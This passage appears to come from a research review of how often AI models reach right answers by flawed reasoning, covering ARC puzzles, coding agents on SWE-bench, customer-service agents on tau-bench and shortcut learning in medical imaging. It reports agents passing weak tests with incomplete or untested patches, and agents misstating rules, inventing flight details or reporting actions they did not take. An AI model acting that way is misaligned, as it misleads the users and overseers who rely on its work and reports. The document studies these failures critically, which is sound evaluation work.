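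With text grids and access to programming tools, OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% for people in an earlier study. But o3 gave an unintended rule for 20.9% of its right grids and an incorrect one for 6.3%. The figures were 19.7% and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9.5% and 9.1% for Claude. Among people's right grids with a rule clear enough to classify, 3.9% had an unintended rule and 5.0% an incorrect one. However, the people saw pictures instead of digits, so they had no numbers to exploit.

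The published percentages also let us calculate how often each kind of rule led to a correct grid. Intended and unintended rules both fit the examples, so comparing them comes close to testing whether flawed evidence predicts failure on something new.

| Model | Right grids with an intended rule | Right grids with an unintended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
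| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

The gap is about 40 points for every model. This is some of the best evidence in mathematics or puzzles that when a rule fits the known examples, the reasoning behind it still matters for new ones. It also shows that wrong evidence often leads to right answers. In one puzzle with only two plausible outputs, a rule that ignored the concept would still be right about half the time.

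Difficulty probably explains part of the gap. Unintended rules were most common in tasks about which shape is at the top or bottom of a stack and tasks about cleaning up stray cells, and models did badly on these tasks overall. A hard puzzle could lead a model both to choose an unintended rule and to make mistakes when drawing the grid.

A model can also find the right rule and still produce a wrong grid. When Gemini received the puzzles as pictures, it produced the intended rule for 23.5% of the test grids but the correct grid for only 5.8%. Its accuracy therefore understated its ability to find the concepts.

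The rules o3 gave were less stable than its answers. Beger and colleagues gave it 48 of the test grids three times each. Its answers were all right or all wrong for 81% of the grids, but its rules fell into the same class all three times for only 54%. Seeing a flawed rule once is therefore limited evidence about what the model will do next time, as it was with Qwen's unsupported claims in Bronder's experiment.

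### Changing the problem

A functional variant is a new version of a problem that has different details but is solved by the same method. Researchers can produce as many variants as they want by writing the problem as a short program that fills in the details and calculates the answer. A model that worked out the original answer should also solve the variants, while one that recalled it should usually fail.

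Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, built 1,600 new puzzles from programs that each combine a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. One program might draw a rectangle surrounded by small markers, select the markers inside the rectangle and turn them green. Every puzzle has three examples and ten test grids, so a model has to apply the same rule ten times.

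Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the openly available models tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. One right grid is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve the whole puzzle.

A model with the right rule could still fail this test. If it had a 5% chance of slipping on each grid, it would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues didn't collect and classify the models' rules, so their results can't separate slips from unintended rules. Flawed puzzles are probably not the cause, since the researchers reviewed the puzzles by hand, and for 69% of them, at least one model solved each of the ten grids.

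They also trained a much smaller model, VARC, on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and for 58% with 24. This fits the researchers' earlier suspicion that three examples were too few to stop the model from learning partial rules or shortcuts. More examples could also have helped in other ways, such as giving the model more practice at drawing the grids.

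Another approach is to change something that shouldn't matter. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as ! and &. The accuracy of GPT-5.2 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, it fell from 22.5% to 16.8% and from 23.5% to 13.5%. The researchers suspect that the model has adapted too closely to the digits and may use their numerical properties as shortcuts. Grids made of symbols might also be harder for the model to read, and the researchers didn't check which rules it had used before the change.

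Changing a question can also expose a problem behind an explanation that looks sound. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that reverse the order of two things, such as two places or two films, so that one answer must be "yes" and the other "no". They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and the published example gave a sensible reason: India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. When they reversed the question, it still answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, which was now wrong. The published explanation for this answer was that places on different continents can't be south of each other in any meaningful way.

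Under the researchers' criteria, the share of pairs with this kind of systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small extended-thinking budget to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. They attribute these contradictions to hidden biases towards "yes" or "no" on certain kinds of question. An auditor who read only the explanation about hemispheres would have no reason to expect a failure.

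No study seems to have sorted a model's right answers into sound and flawed ones and then followed each group onto changed versions of the same problems. The missing table would have a row for sound solutions and a row for each type of flaw. It would need two columns, one for accuracy when the model tries the original problem again and one for accuracy on the variants, because Claude's reruns show that a success can disappear without any change. Write r for accuracy on the rerun and v for accuracy on the variants. The extra loss that goes with flawed reasoning is then:

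(r_flawed − v_flawed) − (r_sound − v_sound)

For example, if flawed successes fell from 50% on the rerun to 20% on the variants, and sound ones from 90% to 85%, the extra loss would be 25 points. The two groups would also need problems of similar difficulty.

Researchers could already do a rough test of whether a model that solves a puzzle with an unintended rule tends to fail when the test grid changes. Each ConceptARC puzzle has three test grids that share the same examples, and Beger and colleagues have published their classifications of the model's rules. Researchers could take the grids that a model got right with an unintended rule and check how it did on the puzzle's other two grids. However, the model answered each grid in a separate conversation, so it may have used a different rule each time.

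## Software and customer-service agents: passed tasks with faulty procedure

An agent's trajectory shows what the agent did, such as which files it opened, whether it ran any tests and whether it looked up an order before cancelling it. A faulty procedure is therefore easier to spot than faulty reasoning in a written solution to a mathematics problem. It is harder to tell whether the fault matters, partly because the automatic tests that agents pass are often weak.

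### Scoring the route to a fix

Sahoo and colleagues studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch, which is a change to the project's code, and the patch passes if the changed code satisfies a set of tests. The researchers collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 of the problems. Their method, AgentLens, compares each run with other passing runs on the same problem, so they analysed only the 47 problems with at least five passing runs. This left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

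AgentLens labels each step of a run as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on earlier steps, so reading a file counts as exploration at first but as verification once the agent has edited that file.

The software then merges passing runs into a reference graph. Runs that start with equivalent steps, such as the same search made with different tools, share a path that branches where they diverge. Each branch is a known way of solving the problem. AgentLens never scores a run against a graph that includes that run.

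The score, q, is a weighted sum of six parts, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

q = 0.25 × coverage + 0.25 × coherence + 0.18 × stages + 0.12 × order + 0.10 × alignment + 0.10 × outcome

- Coverage is the share of steps on the best-matching path that the run also took.
- Coherence is high if the agent moves forward from exploring to editing to testing, and low if it keeps going back or blindly retrying.
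- Stages is the share of the reference's kinds of step, such as verification, that the run matched at least once.
- Order is how closely the run's sequence of stages follows the reference.
- Alignment is how well the individual steps match, taking their order into account.
- Outcome is 100 for a passing run and 0 for a failing one.

Coherence is the share of forward moves among all forward and backward moves, multiplied by the share of moves that aren't blind retries. If an agent moves forward six times and back twice, and a third of its moves are blind retries, its coherence is 6/8 × 2/3, or 50 out of 100.

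Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run "ideal" if it scores 70 or more, "solid" if it scores from 47 to just under 70, and "lucky" if it scores below 47. They found 229 ideal runs (20.2%), 785 solid ones (69.1%) and 122 lucky ones (10.7%). The lucky share of a model's passing runs ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. The software also sorted the lucky runs into five categories.

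| Category | Lucky runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 (34.4%) | Repeated similar attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 (33.6%) | Fixed part of the problem, and the tests didn't cover the rest |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 (15.6%) | Made a quick fix and stopped without testing it |
| Divergent but valid | 15 (12.3%) | Solved the problem in an unusual but legitimate way |
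| Excessive exploration | 5 (4.1%) | Searched at great length without focus |

### What the lucky label measures

The cutoff of 47 comes from a different score, f, which Sahoo and colleagues built to separate passing runs from failing ones. They used 278 pilot runs to choose the weights and cutoff that did this best, then rounded the cutoff from 46.4 up to 47 and applied it to q. But 35% of f's weight is on whether exploring, editing and testing happen at the usual points in a run, which q leaves out, so a good cutoff for f may not be a good one for q.

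Even a well-chosen cutoff would only pick out passing runs that resemble failing ones, which doesn't show that they relied on wrong evidence. In one of the divergent-but-valid runs, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and confirmed that the fix worked. AgentLens still classified the run as lucky because it overlapped with only 11.3% of the reference. Leaving out the whole divergent-but-valid category lowers the lucky share from 10.7% to 9.4%.

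Excessive exploration is also a poor example of relying on wrong evidence. In the most extreme case, GPT-4.1 made a one-line fix to the web framework Django, ran the relevant tests successfully, and then spent 57 more steps rereading the same directories. The extra steps were wasteful, but they give no reason to doubt the fix.

The share of lucky runs also depends on which runs go into the graph. It fell to 8.3% when the researchers rebuilt each graph from five randomly chosen passing runs, none of them from the model being tested.

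A model's lucky share is only weakly correlated with its pass rate (−0.18 across the eight models, calculated from the published figures). GPT-4o had a pass rate of 34.9% and a lucky share of 4.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 77.3% and a lucky share of 18.7%. Nearly half of Opus 4.6's lucky runs (17 of 35) were quick fixes that it didn't test.

Incomplete fixes are the closest match to a right answer from wrong evidence. The agent treats a symptom, and the patch passes because no test covers the rest of the problem. AgentLens classifies a fix as incomplete based on its low overlap with other runs (an average of 16.7% in this category), so some of these patches could be complete fixes that took a different approach.

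Other lucky runs may not contain a fix at all. One problem, from the Requests library, accounted for 16 of the 122 lucky runs. In one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library's source code. In another, GPT-4.1 searched for 34 steps and made no edit. Both runs passed, so a pass on this problem is poor evidence that the agent can fix the bug.

### Passing patches under stricter review

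Stronger tests and human reviewers can show whether a passing patch really works. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used stronger tests and found that the benchmark's checks skip test files the original developers didn't modify, which makes agents look significantly better than they are. The researchers also built PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which an agent's patch and the developers' own patch behave differently. Reviewers can use these differences to decide where to look for errors, though a difference isn't always an error, since the bug report may leave some behaviour unspecified.

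METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, took the second approach in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing who or what had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, so some of their rejections reflect taste or chance. METR therefore divided approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer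 review than under the tests.

A maintainer could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, because it broke other code or because its quality was poor. The first two are failures that the tests missed, and users could run into them later. Poor quality may only mean that the patch ignores the project's style. Much of Claude Opus 4's improvement over its predecessor consisted of patches that now passed the tests but still had quality problems.

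In the review, each model had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after feedback, and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better.

These two studies come closest to measuring later failure in software, but they re-examine the same patch by a stricter standard instead of giving the agent a new problem. They also judge the patch without considering the trajectory that produced it. It would be useful to give maintainers the passing patches from AgentLens and see whether they reject the lucky ones more often than the others.

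SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value as a benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. In September 2026 the group cited two flaws that OpenAI had announced in February: models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, chosen from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%). Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers often wrote such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid fixes.

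METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit looked at problems that models often failed, so this finding doesn't contradict it.

Both flaws make it harder to study whether lucky runs predict failure. An agent that remembers a fix from training can produce a short, tidy trajectory and get a high AgentLens score, while a run marked as failing may contain a good patch.

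### Corrupt successes in customer service

Customer-service tasks come with written rules, so an auditor can compare an agent's behaviour with those rules instead of with other runs. Cao and colleagues did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers of an airline or an online shop. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task.

Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four integrity checks:

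- Policy compliance: did the agent's actions follow the rules?
- Policy faithfulness: did it describe the rules correctly to the customer?
- Execution consistency: did it do what it said it had done?
- Data faithfulness: did it report prices, dates and other details as the system gave them?

Each success was judged on the four checks and two more: whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered their questions. A success with any violation counted as a "corrupt success". The table gives the share of successes that were corrupt, calculated from the published success rates, and the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four trials.

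| Agent and task type | Corrupt successes | All four trials successful | All four successful and free of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The drop in the last column is large partly because it requires four clean runs instead of one. If each of GPT-5's retail successes had an independent 73% chance of being clean, about 29% of the tasks it solved four times would have four clean runs. The actual figure was about 41% (24 out of 58). The other five rows show the same pattern, so violations evidently cluster in certain tasks. An agent's procedure on one trial may therefore help predict its procedure on another trial of the same task.

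GPT-5 judged all of these runs, including its own. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, with similar results for each model. They also checked 150 randomly chosen errors of other kinds and confirmed 89%. This is good evidence that the violations GPT-5 reported were mostly real, but it doesn't show how many GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 could have overlooked its own mistakes more often than other models' and still done well on these checks.

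The benchmark itself caused some accidental successes, because its simulated customer occasionally confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry it out. The gate also treats every violation as equally serious, whether the agent misstates a minor rule or gives a refund that policy forbids.

Many corrupt successes are already failures. Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details, which would have left a real customer with false information, yet the benchmark didn't count this as a failure. These cases are a good reason to distrust the score, but they don't test whether a harmless-looking flaw predicts a harmful one.

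### Changes made without looking

Skipping a lookup is a flaw that does no harm until the facts change. Suppose an agent cancels an order without checking whether it has shipped. The cancellation is correct and the agent passes if the order hasn't shipped, but the same procedure breaks the rules if it has.

τ-bench lets agents make this mistake. As *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains, some of its tools carry out any properly written request, even one that the policy forbids. The rules exist only in a document that the agent is supposed to follow.

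*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts such "near misses" in retail runs that passed. With PolicyGuide, a system meant to keep agents within policy, 59 of 170 successful changes (34.7%) lacked at least one required lookup. With PolicyGuard, an earlier safeguard, 80 of 169 (47.3%) did. Software derived the list of required lookups from the policy, so any mistakes in that list would affect the counts.

A near miss closely resembles the unsupported claims in Bronder's experiment. Bronder's forced checks suggest that requiring the agent to do the lookup before it can act could help.

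Repeating a task may not expose a flaw like this. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), an agent claimed that a customer's gift card would cover a fare difference of $192, and the safeguard approved the payment without evidence of the balance. In another task, the safeguard approved a booking on a flight that didn't exist on the requested date. The simulated airline rejected both requests, so its database stayed unchanged and both tasks received full marks in all four trials. In a booking system with weaker checks, the same behaviour could have caused real errors.

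### Straying from the usual tools

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent's procedure differs between its successes and its failures. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Wilson Lee (2026) used runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Twenty-two models had attempted each task three times. In 515 model-task combinations, the model had at least one success and one failure, and Lee could analyse 488 of these.

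For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. Adherence measures how well a run's tools match that list:

adherence = tools in both the run and the list / tools in either

If the list has three tools and a run uses those three and one other, the run's adherence is 3/4, or 0.75. On average, adherence was 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed runs by the same model on the same task. The difference was positive in only 59.8% of the 488 model-task combinations.

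Each comparison keeps the model and task the same, which rules out differences in ability or difficulty as explanations. To claim that straying from the usual tools causes failure, Lee also assumes that the random variation between runs is unrelated to how they would have turned out. But that variation affects everything an agent does, including its choice of tools. An agent that misreads a file early on might both try unusual tools and fail, without the tools causing the failure. Lee acknowledges that such an unobserved cause is possible.

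Adherence did not clearly differ during the first half of a run, and most of the gap appeared in the last quarter. Lee interprets this as gradual drift, since an unusual tool call made another one 22.7 percentage points more likely. It could also mean that agents turn to unusual tools once a run is already going badly. In one failed run, an agent made the same first five choices as in its successful run, switched to a different tool for fetching a web page, and then made 32 more unusual calls without ever writing the required file.

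Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs to test this, and assumes that a restarted run would reach the adherence of a successful one and that adherence causes success.

The comparison among successful runs is more relevant to flawed successes, but the difference is smaller. Average adherence was 0.665 when the model succeeded all three times and 0.644 when it also failed at least once. An unusual procedure in a successful run therefore goes with slightly less reliable performance on the same task. The comparison covers different models and tasks, which may account for the difference.

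### Following flawed successes to later runs

None of these studies sorts an agent's successes into sound and flawed ones and then follows both groups to later tasks. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems, which store an agent's past records and retrieve them when needed. One part of the study checked whether right answers cited enough of the supporting records. Another asked 132 questions at five points in time as new records arrived. The study didn't connect the results of the two parts.

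For example, a traveller's hotel booking might move from a foreign city to one in the traveller's home country. The number of trips abroad then falls by one, although no record contains that number. Among questions the memory systems had previously answered correctly, they were still right on 91% to 93% when the answer stayed the same, but on only 36% to 64% when it changed. Gao and colleagues didn't report whether the systems were more likely to fail after a change if their earlier right answers had poor citations, which would directly test the claim.

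Researchers could also test whether flawed successes predict failure by running an agent ten times on each of many tasks. They would choose one successful run per task at random, and an auditor would label it as sound or flawed without seeing the other nine. If flawed successes are a useful warning, the other nine runs should fail more often on tasks where the auditor labeled the chosen run as flawed.

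The researchers have to compare different tasks rather than a sound success and a flawed one on the same task. Each trial starts afresh, so a flaw in one can't cause a failure in another, and two successes on the same task would be compared against almost the same set of other trials. Because tasks vary in difficulty, the researchers must also account for that, for instance by using other models' success rates.

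Existing data would allow a smaller version. Cao and colleagues' study includes four trials of each τ-bench task, so an auditor could use one trial to predict the other three. The AgentLens data average nearly five runs for each pairing of model and problem.

In further trials, the researchers could change the fact that the agent ignored in the flawed run. In the shop example, they would mark the order as shipped and change nothing else. Repeating the run without the lookup would then fail, so the researchers would start the agent again and measure how often it skips the lookup. They could then compare the extra loss after flawed and sound successes, as with the mathematics problems.

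Lee proposes a related experiment to test what causes failure. Researchers would copy a run at the point where it starts to drift, let one copy continue and steer the other back towards the usual tools. The same method could test whether skipping a lookup causes failure, by forcing the lookup in only one copy.

The later trials of software agents would also need stronger tests or human reviewers, because an incomplete patch will pass the same weak tests every time the agent writes it.

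## Medical imaging and hospital prediction: failures at new sites

Medical models often move to new hospitals, whereas coding agents usually face the same kind of test again. Pneumonia is the same disease at a new hospital, but the scanners, the markers on the X-rays and the mix of patients may differ. The move is therefore a natural test of whether the model relied on signs of disease or on something that happened to accompany them at the first hospital. This test is more realistic than planting a cue, but its results are harder to interpret because many things change at once.

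Most of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a random patient with a disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They used X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, only for testing. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

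The AUC of 0.931 was misleading. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH, so a network could score well by identifying where each X-ray came from, without detecting signs of pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the same network on each source separately, where knowing the source doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

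The network therefore did about as well in Indiana as it did within either of its own hospitals, but it lost the benefit of telling hospitals apart. It did better in Indiana than the two networks trained on one source each, which scored 0.725 and 0.756, though these estimates are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. Those two networks had scored 0.750 and 0.802 at their own hospitals, and their drops in Indiana were too small to rule out chance. Each did significantly worse at the other's hospital.

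After measuring these losses, Zech and colleagues looked for the hospital cue by training another network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right, but the source could be identified without them. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, they found that an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

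They then tested the suspected cue by building five training sets of the same size, each with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varying only how those cases were divided between the two sources.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
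| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The order of the five networks reverses completely. This reversal is much better evidence than the original drop because the researchers set the strength of the cue before testing in Indiana. It also shows that a developer could have found the problem without a third hospital by checking the score within each source.

### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

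Early in the pandemic, several groups announced networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system from the same kind of data. All 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection made up largely of figures from scientific papers, while the negative ones all came from the NIH. Any difference between the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, was therefore a perfect cue in training.

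The networks did well on new X-rays from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues expected training on the Valencia data to work better, because its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. The networks trained on that data also did well on familiar data and poorly on data from elsewhere.

The researchers took the drop in performance as a sign that the networks relied on the wrong cues, so they had to rule out other explanations. Performance also dropped with simpler networks. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it, so it wasn't just because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

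The researchers identified the cues after the failure. Heat maps highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the images as well as the lungs. They also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it often added or removed markers too.

Heat maps can mislead, so DeGrave and colleagues altered the images directly. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose by 13.85, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This shows, without relying on the drop in Valencia, that the markers affected the model's predictions, at least for that pair of images.

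Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at the new hospitals, and differences in how patients were positioned also carried over. Part of the score in Valencia may therefore have come from these cues too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, and that testing at another hospital isn't enough to detect a model that relies on the wrong evidence.

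### Sepsis alerts after the doctor has acted

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, estimates each patient's risk every 20 minutes from their electronic record. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked whether the model's correct warnings came early enough to give doctors new information. They scored the model on three sets of predictions from 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

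| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests before the patient met the formal criteria. A correct warning after such an order may tell the doctor nothing new, because the doctor already suspects sepsis. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its predictions could reflect the doctor's suspicion.

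Timing explains part of the drop, though. Records contain less information early in a stay. The median number of orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third sets of predictions, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so more than half of Epic's drop could reflect the difficulty of predicting earlier.

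The model's poor performance was known before this explanation for it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes a validation study by Wong and colleagues that had already found an AUC of 0.63, with only 33% of sepsis cases flagged. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have suspected the problem even earlier. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published on its benefits for patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

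Epic had built the model on data from three other organisations, so Michigan was a new site. However, all three rows of the table come from Michigan, and they compare different points in a patient's stay rather than different hospitals. Testing at more hospitals might not expose the flaw, because doctors elsewhere also order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so q′ in the exposure formula would stay close to q.

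Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own records, but the inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems.

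The scoring method still makes a large difference. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when scoring used each patient's highest risk estimate before sepsis began, and 0.62 when it used every estimate. Even estimates made before the official start of sepsis may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis.

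### Forecasting the loss before the move

None of these three cases began with a suspicious set of right answers and a forecast. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, did try to forecast a model's score at a new site using only data from the original one. They took each X-ray, heart recording or discharge note and randomly rearranged its contents. A shuffled X-ray keeps the same mix of light and dark pixels but no longer shows a chest, so a doctor can't read it. If a model trained on shuffled images still does well, the data must contain cues that have little to do with anatomy. Their forecast is:

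forecast AUC = ordinary AUC − AUC with shuffled data + 0.5

For lung CT scans, this gives 0.95 − 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.60. The table shows seven of their 11 comparisons. Some values differ from the formula by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Data | Ordinary AUC | AUC with shuffled data | Forecast | Actual AUC on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
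| Lung CT scans | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECGs) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Discharge notes | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Most of the forecasts are good. Ong Ly and colleagues say the forecasts come within 4% on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. The average absolute error is about 5 points, and for heart recordings it is 18. For the Stanford X-rays, the ordinary AUC was a better guide than the forecast.

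Across all 11 comparisons, the correlation between the shuffled score and the points lost is 0.90, calculated from the published figures. The correlation between the ordinary AUC and the points lost is 0.85, so a developer could have predicted the losses nearly as well by expecting the models with the highest ordinary AUC to lose the most. Some of that second correlation is automatic, because the loss is measured from the ordinary AUC. Several comparisons also share a dataset, so they are not all independent.

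The method also tests the data more than the model. The shuffled score comes from a new network that can learn only from the cues, and the original network may have used them less. That could explain the miss on heart recordings. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest this too, saying that models rely less on shortcuts when the true signal is easy to detect.

### Patient demographics and fairness at new hospitals

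In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the training method and the settings. They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's age, sex or race from the network's internal features. The better this classifier did, the more demographic information the network encoded.

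The outcome was fairness, measured as the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease. In Boston, networks that encoded more about a group usually had a larger gap. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, and 0.59 for sex when the task was to find a collapsed lung.

They next asked which network a developer should choose with only the Boston data. They limited the choice to networks with nearly the best accuracy and tested the chosen networks on five outside datasets, in 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and demographic group. Choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on the outside data than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

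Fairness in Boston did not, by itself, reliably predict fairness elsewhere. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.50 to 0.98 and was negative in 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and group. Accuracy in Boston did predict accuracy elsewhere well in every combination, which fits the pattern called "accuracy on the line".

This is one of the few studies to measure a possible flaw first and then test whether it predicts what happens at new hospitals. It supports examining a model's internals before release. But it concerns unequal errors between groups, and it doesn't show that networks that encoded less demographic information kept more of their overall accuracy. Yang and colleagues also note that a network can encode a patient's age without using it, and that some demographic facts are medically relevant, such as sex in breast cancer. Their published p-values, one below 10⁻⁹³, appear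 to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 results, so they overstate how certain the finding is.

### Covered, swapped and erased images

Newer medical models write reports and answer questions, and researchers have mostly tested their grounding by changing the image. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) covered parts of chest X-rays and had eight vision-language models write reports. They looked for findings that stayed in the report after they hid the evidence, and for findings that disappeared when they hid only a neighbouring disease, which suggests that the model had relied on the neighbour. Results varied a lot between models, and those that wrote the best reports weren't necessarily the best grounded. *SHOVIR* compares clean and covered X-rays, so it measures reliance on shortcuts but doesn't test whether performance drops at a new hospital.

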